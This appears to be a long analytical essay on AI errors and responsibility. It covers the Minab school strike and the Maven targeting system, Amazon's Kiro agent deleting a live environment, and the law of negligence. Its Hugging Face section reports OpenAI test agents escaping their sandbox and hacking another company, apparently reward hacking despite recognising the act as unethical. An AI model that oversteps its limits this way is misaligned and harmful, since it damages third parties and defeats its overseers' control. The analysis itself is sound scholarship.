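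### How the school stayed on the target list

The school had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises another CNN report. The watchtowers had also come down, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were blue and pink. Yet The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), citing people briefed on the investigation, reported that the building was still coded as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, passed the file to Central Command.

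An intelligence analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

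Staffing cuts then weakened two checks that might have caught the error. After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary, he sharply reduced the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had been updating the list of schools, hospitals and other sites that US forces must not strike. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, says that the cuts stopped this work and that the list was well known to be out of date while he worked there. The cuts therefore removed people who were repairing an existing weakness. Hegseth's cuts also reduced the number of full-time specialists in civilian harm at Central Command from ten to one. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, no such specialist assessed the school before the strike.

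In the run-up to the war, analysts had thousands of records to update and not enough time. Harici reports that they prioritized moving targets and sites that directly threatened US forces, and left fixed buildings for later. This made sense if the main danger was that a target had moved, but a building's use can change while it stays in place. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

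CNN's three sources said the target software sent senior commanders automated warnings that the intelligence on some targets was years old and needed checking again. A target could join the strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and commanders approved the list despite the warnings. Two of the sources put this down to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

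### Where the Maven system came in

The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan strikes in one program. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents, and it can suggest targets. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

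In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, Albergotti (2026) rejected the theory that AI had caused the deaths. Former military officials told him that the Guard compound had probably been on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

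Six months later, Bloomberg described the findings of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, summarises Bloomberg's report. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. US officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the sites Maven recommended for the first day included the school. Neither CCTV nor EconoTimes says how many staff trusted Maven too much, or whether they handled the Minab target.

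The two accounts, "humans, not AI" and "overreliance on AI", conflict less than they seem to, because relying too much on AI is a human error. They differ more on whether Maven helped to select the school, but both could be right if Maven drew on the old list. Its recommendation would then have repeated the record that the officers already had, and an officer who took it as confirmation would have counted one source twice.

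The US would very possibly have struck the school without Maven, since the record was wrong and commanders had already passed over the warnings about its age. The best argument that AI made a difference is that it sped up targeting. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, which lets a headquarters approve far more targets than its staff can examine. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 1,000 proposed targets were really civilian sites. Three independent checks that each missed 10 per cent would let through an average of one civilian site per hundred such campaigns. If all three missed the same 10 per cent, they would let through an average of one per campaign. But speed alone does not prevent checking, and commanders could have used the hours saved to look at new photographs.

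For the Minab school the odds were worse than in the example, because the record was already wrong. No number of checks against it could have revealed the error, but the 2019 note, a recent photograph, an up-to-date no-strike list or a business directory could have. Staff might also have found the error through target vetting, an optional step that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it isn't clear whether anyone ordered vetting.

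Unlike the other checks in this chain, a warning that a record is ten years old depends only on the record's date, so it works even when the contents are wrong. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings worked and commanders overrode them. Staff who received only an approved target coded as military, with no mention of its age, made something close to a forced error. The commanders' error was not forced, because although they were under pressure to produce targets quickly, they had a warning and the authority to leave a target off the list.

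### What the UN mission found

In September 2026 the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for two strikes in February, on the school and on a sports facility, and that these were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Anzalone writes in *UN Report* (2026) that the mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door.

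The mission's conclusion that the US aimed at that building is compatible with the stale record, because the people who aimed at it may have been wrong about what it was. In the terms used for everyday errors, a missile straying from the base would have been something like a slip, whereas hitting the intended building because of a false belief about its use is a mistake. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also interprets the preliminary evidence as showing a direct attack based on outdated intelligence and an apparent failure to verify the target.

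Press accounts quote the mission differently. In EconoTimes the crime is "making a civilian object the object of an attack", and in Anzalone it is launching an indiscriminate attack. The quotations may refer to different strikes. Whether a mistaken attack can be a crime depends on the law of war and on what the commanders knew.

### Sorting the failures at Minab

| Reported failure | Kind of error |
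| --- | --- |
| The DIA still coded the school as a military target | None of the three: an ordinary intelligence error |
| The 2019 note stayed in an unconnected tool | None: a latent condition |
| Cuts removed civilian-harm specialists | None: a policy decision that weakened a check |
| Commanders bypassed warnings to check old intelligence again | None, or with AI if the warnings came from an AI system |
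| Maven had no adequate check for stale or conflicting data | In AI, if a competent team would have built one |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | About AI |
| Staff accepted Maven's recommendations without the checks expected of them | With AI |

Maven's recommendation of the school was also an AI error, even if the cause was the stale record.

The stale record is harder to classify than the table suggests. It falls outside the three kinds because the DIA would have made the same error without Maven. But once Central Command fed the record into Maven, it became part of the system's input, and an engineer could reasonably call it a data error in AI. The warnings are also hard to classify. Harici says both databases indicated which information needed updating, but only MARS uses AI. Bypassing a message from the older database is a failure to heed ordinary software. It is also a violation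 if the rules required a fresh check, and possibly only a bad decision if they did not.

The missing check in Maven raises the question of whether a competent team would have included it. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes that let the system reassess the underlying intelligence and flag anomalies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. They could evidently build roughly the feature that some staff thought Maven already had. They also had reason to think of it earlier, since US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. This is fairly good evidence of an error in AI, although a check that looks obvious after a disaster may have been one of many possible improvements before it.

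Palantir's reply doesn't settle the question. If Maven was never meant to flag bad intelligence, the staff who expected it to do so had a false belief about the system, which supports calling this an error about AI. But someone still had to decide that the system would go without such a check, and to make sure its users knew. The reply leaves open whether that was Palantir, the Maven office or Central Command. Even the improved system cannot correct the official databases, so a stale record that Maven flags will stay there until a person changes it.

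### The Kiro outage at Amazon

A much less serious incident is also hard to describe with a single label. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, makes a coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In mid-December 2025, a tool that lets AWS customers track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region in mainland China.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro change the system and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings that the service ran on. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers also had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required. The employees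 described the outage as one of at least two recent disruptions involving AI tools.

Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company called the event extremely limited and denied that a second incident had affected AWS.

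Amazon was right to include the permissions in what it called "user error". An engineer without the power to delete the environment could not have passed that power on to Kiro, so tighter access would have prevented the outage whatever the agent decided. But the label doesn't explain why nobody else had to approve the change, or who set the permissions. The engineer had more access than expected, but he may not have granted it to himself. Setting what an agent may do is part of configuring the system, so the excess access is an error in AI by the definitions used for the three kinds of error, even though Amazon used the label to say that AI was not the problem. The safety engineers' term, "use error", would have left open who was at fault.

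"Not AI error" is also doubtful. If the engineer wanted a fault repaired without interrupting the service, deleting the environment was an AI error, and the permissions only explain why the deletion went through. If the engineer had told Kiro that the environment was disposable, the instruction was the mistake and the agent did nothing wrong. The engineer may also have expected Kiro to ask first, as it does by default, which would add an error about AI. The engineer's instructions and the agent's log would be needed to tell which of these happened.

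The opposite label, that an AI coding bot took down an Amazon service, includes the agent's choice but leaves out the people who made it possible. It also suggests that the remedy is a better agent, when a second reviewer or narrower permissions might have been enough.

Amazon's strongest argument, that any tool could have caused the same outage, doesn't show that every tool is equally likely to cause one. Suppose, using invented rates, that an engineer repairing a small fault chooses to delete a live environment once in 10,000 repairs, and an agent does so once in 1,000. With identical permissions, the agent would cause ten times as many outages over the same number of repairs. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish a comparison. Permissions that are safe enough for a cautious person may be too broad for an agent that works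 faster and chooses repairs by different standards.

After the outage, Amazon introduced safeguards that included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review addresses the problem of dependent checks. When an agent acts with its user's permissions and nobody else looks, the engineer's trust in the agent is the only check on both of them. A colleague who reads the proposed change adds a second check, unless they simply accept the agent's own summary of what it will do. Amazon would have had less reason to change the rules for everyone if it had believed that one engineer had blundered.

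### Which claims rest on anonymous sources

Some of the evidence about Minab is public. Anyone can compare the satellite images, Airwars lists the dead by name, and Bryant described the cuts to his office on the record. But almost everything about what happened inside the targeting process comes from anonymous sources, including the accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and Maven's recommendation of the school. The staff who said they expected Maven to flag stale data were also anonymous.

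The Associated Press, CNN and the Los Angeles Times all describe an analyst whose discovery never reached the right people, which makes the note one of the better-supported claims. But their sources may include the same few officials, or different officials who had all read the same draft report. The Los Angeles Times story may also be Bloomberg's, since The Decoder says that the DIA gave its response to Bloomberg. If the reports do overlap, then, as with other dependent checks, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

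Officials may also prefer some explanations to others. Blaming Maven could take pressure off the commanders who approved the list, and blaming an old database could take pressure off both Maven and the commanders. Palantir has an obvious interest in where its responsibility ends. The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing the inquiry's report, which members of Congress say an officer from outside Central Command submitted in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay was due to further investigation of failures that went back years. In October Bloomberg reported a plan to hold the report until after the November elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

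For the Kiro outage, Amazon has confirmed the disruption, the excess permissions and the involvement of an AI tool. The report that the agent decided to delete the environment comes from the Financial Times' unnamed sources. Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation, but its explanation that the wrong permissions were to blame is consistent with the agent having made that decision.

The evidence that several errors occurred at Minab is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular error by Maven's users. The outdated classification and the weakened checks would remain even if every claim about overreliance on AI were false. If those claims are true, better software alone would not have been enough to prevent the strike, because commanders had reportedly already ignored a correct warning.

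## Who is responsible when people and AI err together

At Minab, analysts, commanders and software suppliers may all have contributed to the deaths. Asking who was responsible for such a harm can mean asking who caused it, who is to blame, or who has to answer for it by explaining what happened, compensating the victims and putting things right.

Whoever causes a harm is often not the one to blame for it or the one who must answer for it. A nurse who injects a patient from a wrongly labelled vial causes the harm, but she isn't to blame if she could not have known. Someone at the factory may be to blame, and the hospital still owes the patient an explanation. A person can also be to blame without causing any harm, like a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing. An AI system can cause harm, but it can't compensate anyone or lose a licence, and nobody gains much by resenting it.

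### Is every AI error a human error?

Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about military technology, denies that AI systems fail. In Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, he imagines that software that helps soldiers choose targets has labeled a child playing with a stick as an adult carrying a gun. He argues that if soldiers act on the label and kill the child, the humans are at fault.

He reasons that a computer's outputs follow from its algorithms and code, unless someone has hacked it or it has a strictly technical malfunction. The system that mislabelled the child was therefore working exactly as its makers designed it to. Militaries also accept that machines have no legal responsibility under the laws of war. Since a machine isn't applying the law when its output is right, it isn't breaking the law when its output is wrong. People can both apply the law and break it, so the soldier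 should have caught the misidentification, and if he didn't, he or someone else should answer for it.

The problem is the word "designed". Software can carry out every instruction correctly and still produce a wrong output, just as a stopped clock obeys the laws of mechanics and still shows the wrong time. Holland Michel himself calls the label a misidentification, which implies that there was a right answer and the system missed it.

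His claim works best for systems whose rules people wrote. His example is a rule that marks anything flying towards you at more than 300 knots as a threat, which would include many airliners. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado used similar criteria, and the people who chose them can be asked why. Machine learning is different because, as Holland Michel says, the computer generates its own assumptions during training. Probably nobody at the developer decided that a stick held a certain way should count as a gun.

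A person who could have stopped the attack was not necessarily at fault. Soldiers can judge an output properly only if they know the system's limits, for example that infrared images contain no colours, or that the training data included no children with sticks. Holland Michel insists on this too, and in the Just Security article he accepts that an operator who did not know about the system's hidden assumptions could not be fully to blame. He expects the designers to escape blame as well, because they have legal protection or because the problem never appeared in testing, and he thinks a court martial of the leaders who chose the system is unlikely. He calls the result an "accountability gap". Even a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would be wrong ten times in 10,000 decisions, and he wants militaries to be able to explain how they apply the law in such cases.

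His argument is therefore much stronger as a claim about who must answer for an error than about who was at fault, because even if machines can't be at fault, it is possible that no person was either.

Medsker and Virmani (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *The accountability vacuum*. They say a system that seems to decide something is always working within objectives, limits and options that people chose. When an agent deletes a live environment, as Kiro reportedly did, people had set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Medsker and Virmani argue that the word "autonomous" hides these choices. Engineers use the word for a system that works without step-by-step instructions, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles, which no current AI system can do.

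Medsker and Virmani are right that every AI error has human causes, but a choice that contributes to a harm is an error only if it falls short of some standard. Suppose a team gives an agent narrow permissions, trains it carefully and tests it as well as anyone knows how, and the agent still deletes something it should have kept. The team helped cause the deletion without erring, so some AI errors are not human errors.

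### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that should have been closed. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week later, and it describes their behaviour as unintended. Some of the test tasks may have been impossible, which seems to have pushed the agents towards cheating.

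Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. A person who did that would be to blame. Whether an agent's text shows real understanding is a separate question, but the answer would make little practical difference to Hugging Face, because an agent can't make amends.

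These systems do not seem to have been doing their job exactly as designed. OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks inside the test environment, and nobody told them to attack another company. The behaviour looks like an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward in a way its trainers never intended. If "design" included whatever training happened to produce, every possible behaviour would follow the design, and we could not use the design to decide who was at fault.

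People erred as well. The environment didn't contain the agents, which suggests an error in AI, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Neither "AI error" nor "human error" fully describes the break-in, because human failures let it happen and the agents behaved in ways that no human chose.

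How much blame OpenAI deserves depends largely on what it could have foreseen. California sued the company in November over the Hugging Face hack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the hack one of 80 known incidents and the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and speed before safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also called it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

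That reply only partly helps OpenAI. If every lab knew that models might behave this way, the company can hardly say it had no warning. But if no lab has solved the problem, even a competent team might be unable to train the behaviour out of its models. It is more useful to ask whether such a team would have contained the agents and noticed sooner when they got out. California's claims are still allegations.

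OpenAI had to answer for the attack long before any court could decide whether it was to blame. It published an account of what happened and gave the outside investigators access to the agents' records. A coalition of 15 states also demanded transparency and accountability from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

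### Barassi's theory of AI errors

Veronica Barassi also traces AI errors to people, but to whole societies more than to the soldier or engineer nearest the harm. In the abstract of her 2024 article, reproduced in Ethical Psychology's *Toward a theory of AI errors* (2025), she argues that AI failures arise from the way data and design interact with inequality, commercial pressure and everyday political conflict. In her view, the systems fail because people built them on mistaken ways of producing knowledge. *Sociotechnical Errors* (2025) takes her to mean that systems that promise humanlike knowledge repeat patterns of thought much older than computers.

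The algorithm that used cost as a proxy for medical need fits this theory well. Its error reflected unequal spending on health care, and an investigator who looked only for a careless programmer would probably miss that.

But Barassi's theory is much less help in deciding who should answer for an error. The designers of the cost model made a decision that a competent team could have checked, whatever society they worked in. If an error is attributed to everyone's habits of thought, a company can accept that explanation and change nothing. The theory also explains less about the Hugging Face break-in, where inequality played no obvious part, though Bonta's complaint about growth and speed resembles Barassi's point about commercial pressure. Her theory is most useful for finding errors that a whole profession shares and that no single member is likely to notice.

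### The responsibility gap

Holland Michel's accountability gap resembles a problem that Andreas Matthias named in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, thought that traditional software left no such gap because its errors are always the programmer's. He therefore agreed that AI errors are human errors when the AI is ordinary code, but he thought machines that learn were different. He argued roughly as follows.

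1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect and so gives her control. She is responsible for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, in response to surroundings that its maker doesn't control. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
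4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

He illustrates the second step with a candle. Someone who burns down his house through normal use of a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

In his lift example, the software in a tall office building learns by trial and error where to send the lifts as traffic changes. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it can't predict what a lift will do on a particular morning. It also can't remove every error, because the software has to try things that don't work in order to learn.

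Matthias thought that morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the gap. He did not conclude that society should give up such machines, because he thought simpler ones could not do the work.

The third step is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. Many of today's models stay fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same model that customers will get. The developer can therefore foresee more than the lift's manufacturer can, though far from everything. Matthias similarly argued that people can judge the contents of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, only by testing how it behaves.

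The first step is more doubtful, because it isn't clear how much a person must be able to foresee. Matthias argues that statistics aren't enough, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. But people are often to blame for harms they could foresee only in general. A driver who races through a town is to blame for hitting someone, even though he couldn't have known whom he would hit. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects one journey in 10,000 to strand somebody knows enough to decide whether to sell the lift, even if it can't predict which passenger will be stranded.

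### Replies to Matthias

The most direct reply is to hold people responsible for deploying an unpredictable machine, even if they are not responsible for each thing it does. Matthias anticipated this in a footnote. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts if its manual did not explain the dangers clearly, but he called this a different point and added that there might be no safer system to choose.

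Matthias conceded too much, because people who can't predict a machine can often still limit it. The manufacturer could make the lift answer every call within five minutes, whatever it had learned. To cut its agents off from the internet, OpenAI didn't need to predict what they would try. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then injures a child. Its maker could not have predicted the gallop but could have limited the dog's speed.

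This reply closes most of the responsibility gap, but a company might test a system thoroughly, limit it sensibly, warn its customers and still hurt someone in a way nobody could have foreseen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. Matthias supports the second claim with the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. That seems acceptable for a lost vehicle, but for an injured child it is acceptable only if somebody still has to answer to the family.

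Others reply that responsibility can be shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for a failure. But people can be responsible even when they are hard to identify. Their shares of blame also don't have to add up to 100 per cent. If two pharmacists must each check a dose and neither does, each has failed completely in her duty, and the other's failure doesn't reduce her blame.

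Sharing responsibility has a well-known danger. Medsker and Virmani write that an agent's failure is "everyone's and no one's". An organisation can reduce that danger by deciding beforehand who will answer for a failure, even if a later inquiry finds others more to blame. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On that view, part of the problem is that some of those who could answer for a harm are powerful enough to refuse.

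### The people who fit AI into an organisation

Discussions of responsibility usually concentrate on a system's developers and users. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that this leaves out the integrators, who fit the system into an existing organisation. Integrators tell developers how people will use the system and make sure that users understand what it shows them. Hardly anyone notices integrators who do the job well, and when something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error".

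Müller and colleagues write about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but one of their examples comes from the Second World War. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that the letters "AF" in Japanese messages stood for Midway, an island in the Pacific. They broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and a Japanese message soon said that "AF" was short of water. Müller and colleagues say that better integration, and above all better training of users, would have led the Japanese to use several codewords for the same place. But the trick worked only because the Americans could already read part of the message, so the failure wasn't purely one of integration.

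Integrators help to answer Matthias because they can often foresee what the other two groups cannot. A developer may not know how a particular hospital works, and a nurse may not know how the model works, but the person who installs it there can find out both. The imaginary hospital's project team, which copied the supplier's alert threshold without a local trial, was an integrator. Similarly, whoever introduced Maven at Central Command should have discovered and corrected the reported belief among some staff that it would flag stale data.

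But integrators don't always have the power to act on what they know. A hospital technician who asks for a local trial and is refused the money has foresight but very little control. Blaming her for the missing trial would only move the unfairness from the user to someone slightly further from the harm. Advice on going to war raises another difficulty. Nobody can know afterwards what would have happened if leaders had decided differently, so integrators could be asked to explain a failure that nobody can prove.

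### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that there would be nobody to hold responsible, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes almost the opposite danger, that people will find somebody too easily. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish says this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

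Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems too, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

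The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

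She contrasts these with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. It wrongly indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so its operators repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the operators escaped blame partly because they could not have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents came to light slowly, after inquiries had already found the manufacturer responsible. She expects moral crumple zones mostly after sudden and highly publicised accidents. By 2019 she saw one forming around the safety driver in the Uber crash.

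Elish argues convincingly that early press coverage exaggerated what individuals at Three Mile Island and on Air France Flight 447 could have done. Her cases can't show how often this happens, because she picked them to illustrate the idea. They also don't rule out some blame, since she accepts that the pilots should initially have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. To call someone a moral crumple zone, we need to know both how much control they had and how much blame they received, because a person can deserve some of the blame and still receive far too much.

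The law can push blame in the same direction. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish says she studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Such a rule can be a sensible way to decide who is accountable, but it becomes unfair when people also take it as proof of who was to blame.

### Experiments on whom people blame

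Three lines of research are relevant to Elish's idea, though none tests all of it. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

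*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Participants considered an employee and a teammate who processed bank loans together and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The teammate was either another person or an AI system, and the story did not show which team member was at fault. Some participants imagined themselves as the employee, while others judged somebody else. They rated the employee's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

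| Study and mistake | Employee judged | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: discrimination | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: serious lending failure | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| 2: filing error | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4: discrimination | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
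| 4: discrimination | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI rather than a human. They still held themselves less responsible than someone else in the same position, by eight to ten points in the fourth study. Having an AI teammate raised ratings by about as much, so participants who imagined working with AI held themselves about as responsible (55.6) as observers held an employee with a human colleague (55.1).

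Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI as less autonomous, or less free to act differently. Their second study supported that explanation. Their other studies did not support the idea that working with AI threatens people's self-worth, or that the effect depends on whether people think AI has a mind. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, which leaves more room to choose analyses that favour a result, but they have published their data, and an effect that appears in all six comparisons is unlikely to be a fluke. It is less certain whether the effect would appear outside the imaginary banks used in the research. They also cite earlier research in which people readily blamed AI for errors, so people may judge an AI differently when it is part of a team than when it acts alone.

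Both sets of experiments support part of Elish's argument, that people tend to blame the machine less when a person and a machine fail together. But neither shows that the blame is unfair. The bank scenarios left out who caused the mistake, so there is no correct share of responsibility to compare with the ratings. If an AI has less freedom to act differently, it is reasonable to hold its human teammate more responsible. Awad and colleagues specified that both had erred, which makes their study a closer match, but a driver may still deserve more blame than a machine if she had more control. Elish also emphasises news coverage of real disasters, which imaginary cases can't reproduce. A more direct test would vary how much control the operator had and measure whether blame fell as control did.

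The third study concerns an earlier step, working out what caused a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed 26 people playing a naval strategy game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for attack, and another recommended how many to use for defence. Players made a series of decisions, each affecting later ones, before they learned whether their overall plan had worked.

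Players changed their approach more after a bad game than after a good one, but the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often failed to identify the decisions that had hurt them and tended to blame one of the two advisers. The researchers inferred this mainly from how people played the next game, but players may change tactics for other reasons, such as curiosity. The sample was also small, and all the players were used to video games.

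The game doesn't test Elish's idea, because the players had no human teammate to blame. If anything, they blamed an AI. The study does show how easily people can get the causes wrong when results arrive late and several systems have given advice. If a bank discovered a discriminatory pattern after a year, an employee trying to explain it would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. If she couldn't work out which decision caused the pattern, she would have little basis for saying who was to blame.

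### Who should answer for each kind of error

Naming the kind of error helps because it directs attention to the people who had some control over it. Suppose software suggests that a scan shows no cancer, and a radiologist signs a report saying the same, but the patient has cancer. The wrong report could have several explanations.

| What happened | Kind of error | Who should answer first |
| --- | --- | --- |
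| The hospital installed the software for a type of scanner it was never tested on | In AI | The team that chose and installed it |
| The radiologist believed the supplier's false claim that the software misses one cancer in 1,000 | About AI | The supplier, and the hospital if it could have checked |
| She had time to read the scan but signed without looking | With AI | The radiologist |
| Her managers gave her ten seconds for each scan | With AI, but forced | The managers |
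| The cancer was invisible to any competent reader, and the software worked as well as its makers had honestly promised | An AI error but not a human error | The hospital, though nobody is to blame |

In the second row, the radiologist made the error about AI, but the supplier should answer for it before she does, because it had more control over whether she held the false belief. If the supplier had stated the true figure clearly and she had ignored it, she would have to answer for the error herself. An investigator can therefore use the kind of error to decide where to start looking, but still has to ask who had the information, time and authority to prevent it.

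The last row shows the part of Matthias's responsibility gap that remains after the replies to him. Nobody deserves blame, but the patient still needs treatment and an explanation. The hospital should provide both because it chose to use the software and can change how its staff use it. If it accepts this duty in advance, it can help the patient without first finding a radiologist to blame.

Several rows can apply at once. If the radiologist signed without looking at a scan from an untested machine, she and the installation team should each answer for their own part. At OpenAI, the staff who set up the test environment and those who should have monitored it may have been different people with different failings. The company can answer to Hugging Face for both failings, but it needs to distinguish them internally because sealing the environment better won't fix poor monitoring.

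## How the law treats each kind of error

If a hospital has promised to take responsibility for its software but refuses to pay when a patient sues, the court has to apply legal categories, which don't divide errors into those in, about and with AI. Negligence and product liability cover most errors in AI, duties to inform and warn cover many errors about AI, and duties of supervision cover errors with AI. Most of these rules belong to civil law, which lets victims seek compensation, or to regulation, which lets an authority fine companies. Criminal law, which lets the state punish people, depends much more on what the accused knew and intended.

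### Careless design and defective products

Someone hurt by a badly designed system can sue its maker for negligence. The victim has to show that the maker owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. This is close to the competent-team standard for errors in AI. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison of costs. On his test, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

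B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a carmaker could stop drivers from using an automated feature on unsuitable roads for $20 a car, and this would prevent one death for every 200,000 cars. If the court values a death at $10 million, the expected saving is $50 a car, so leaving out the precaution is negligent.

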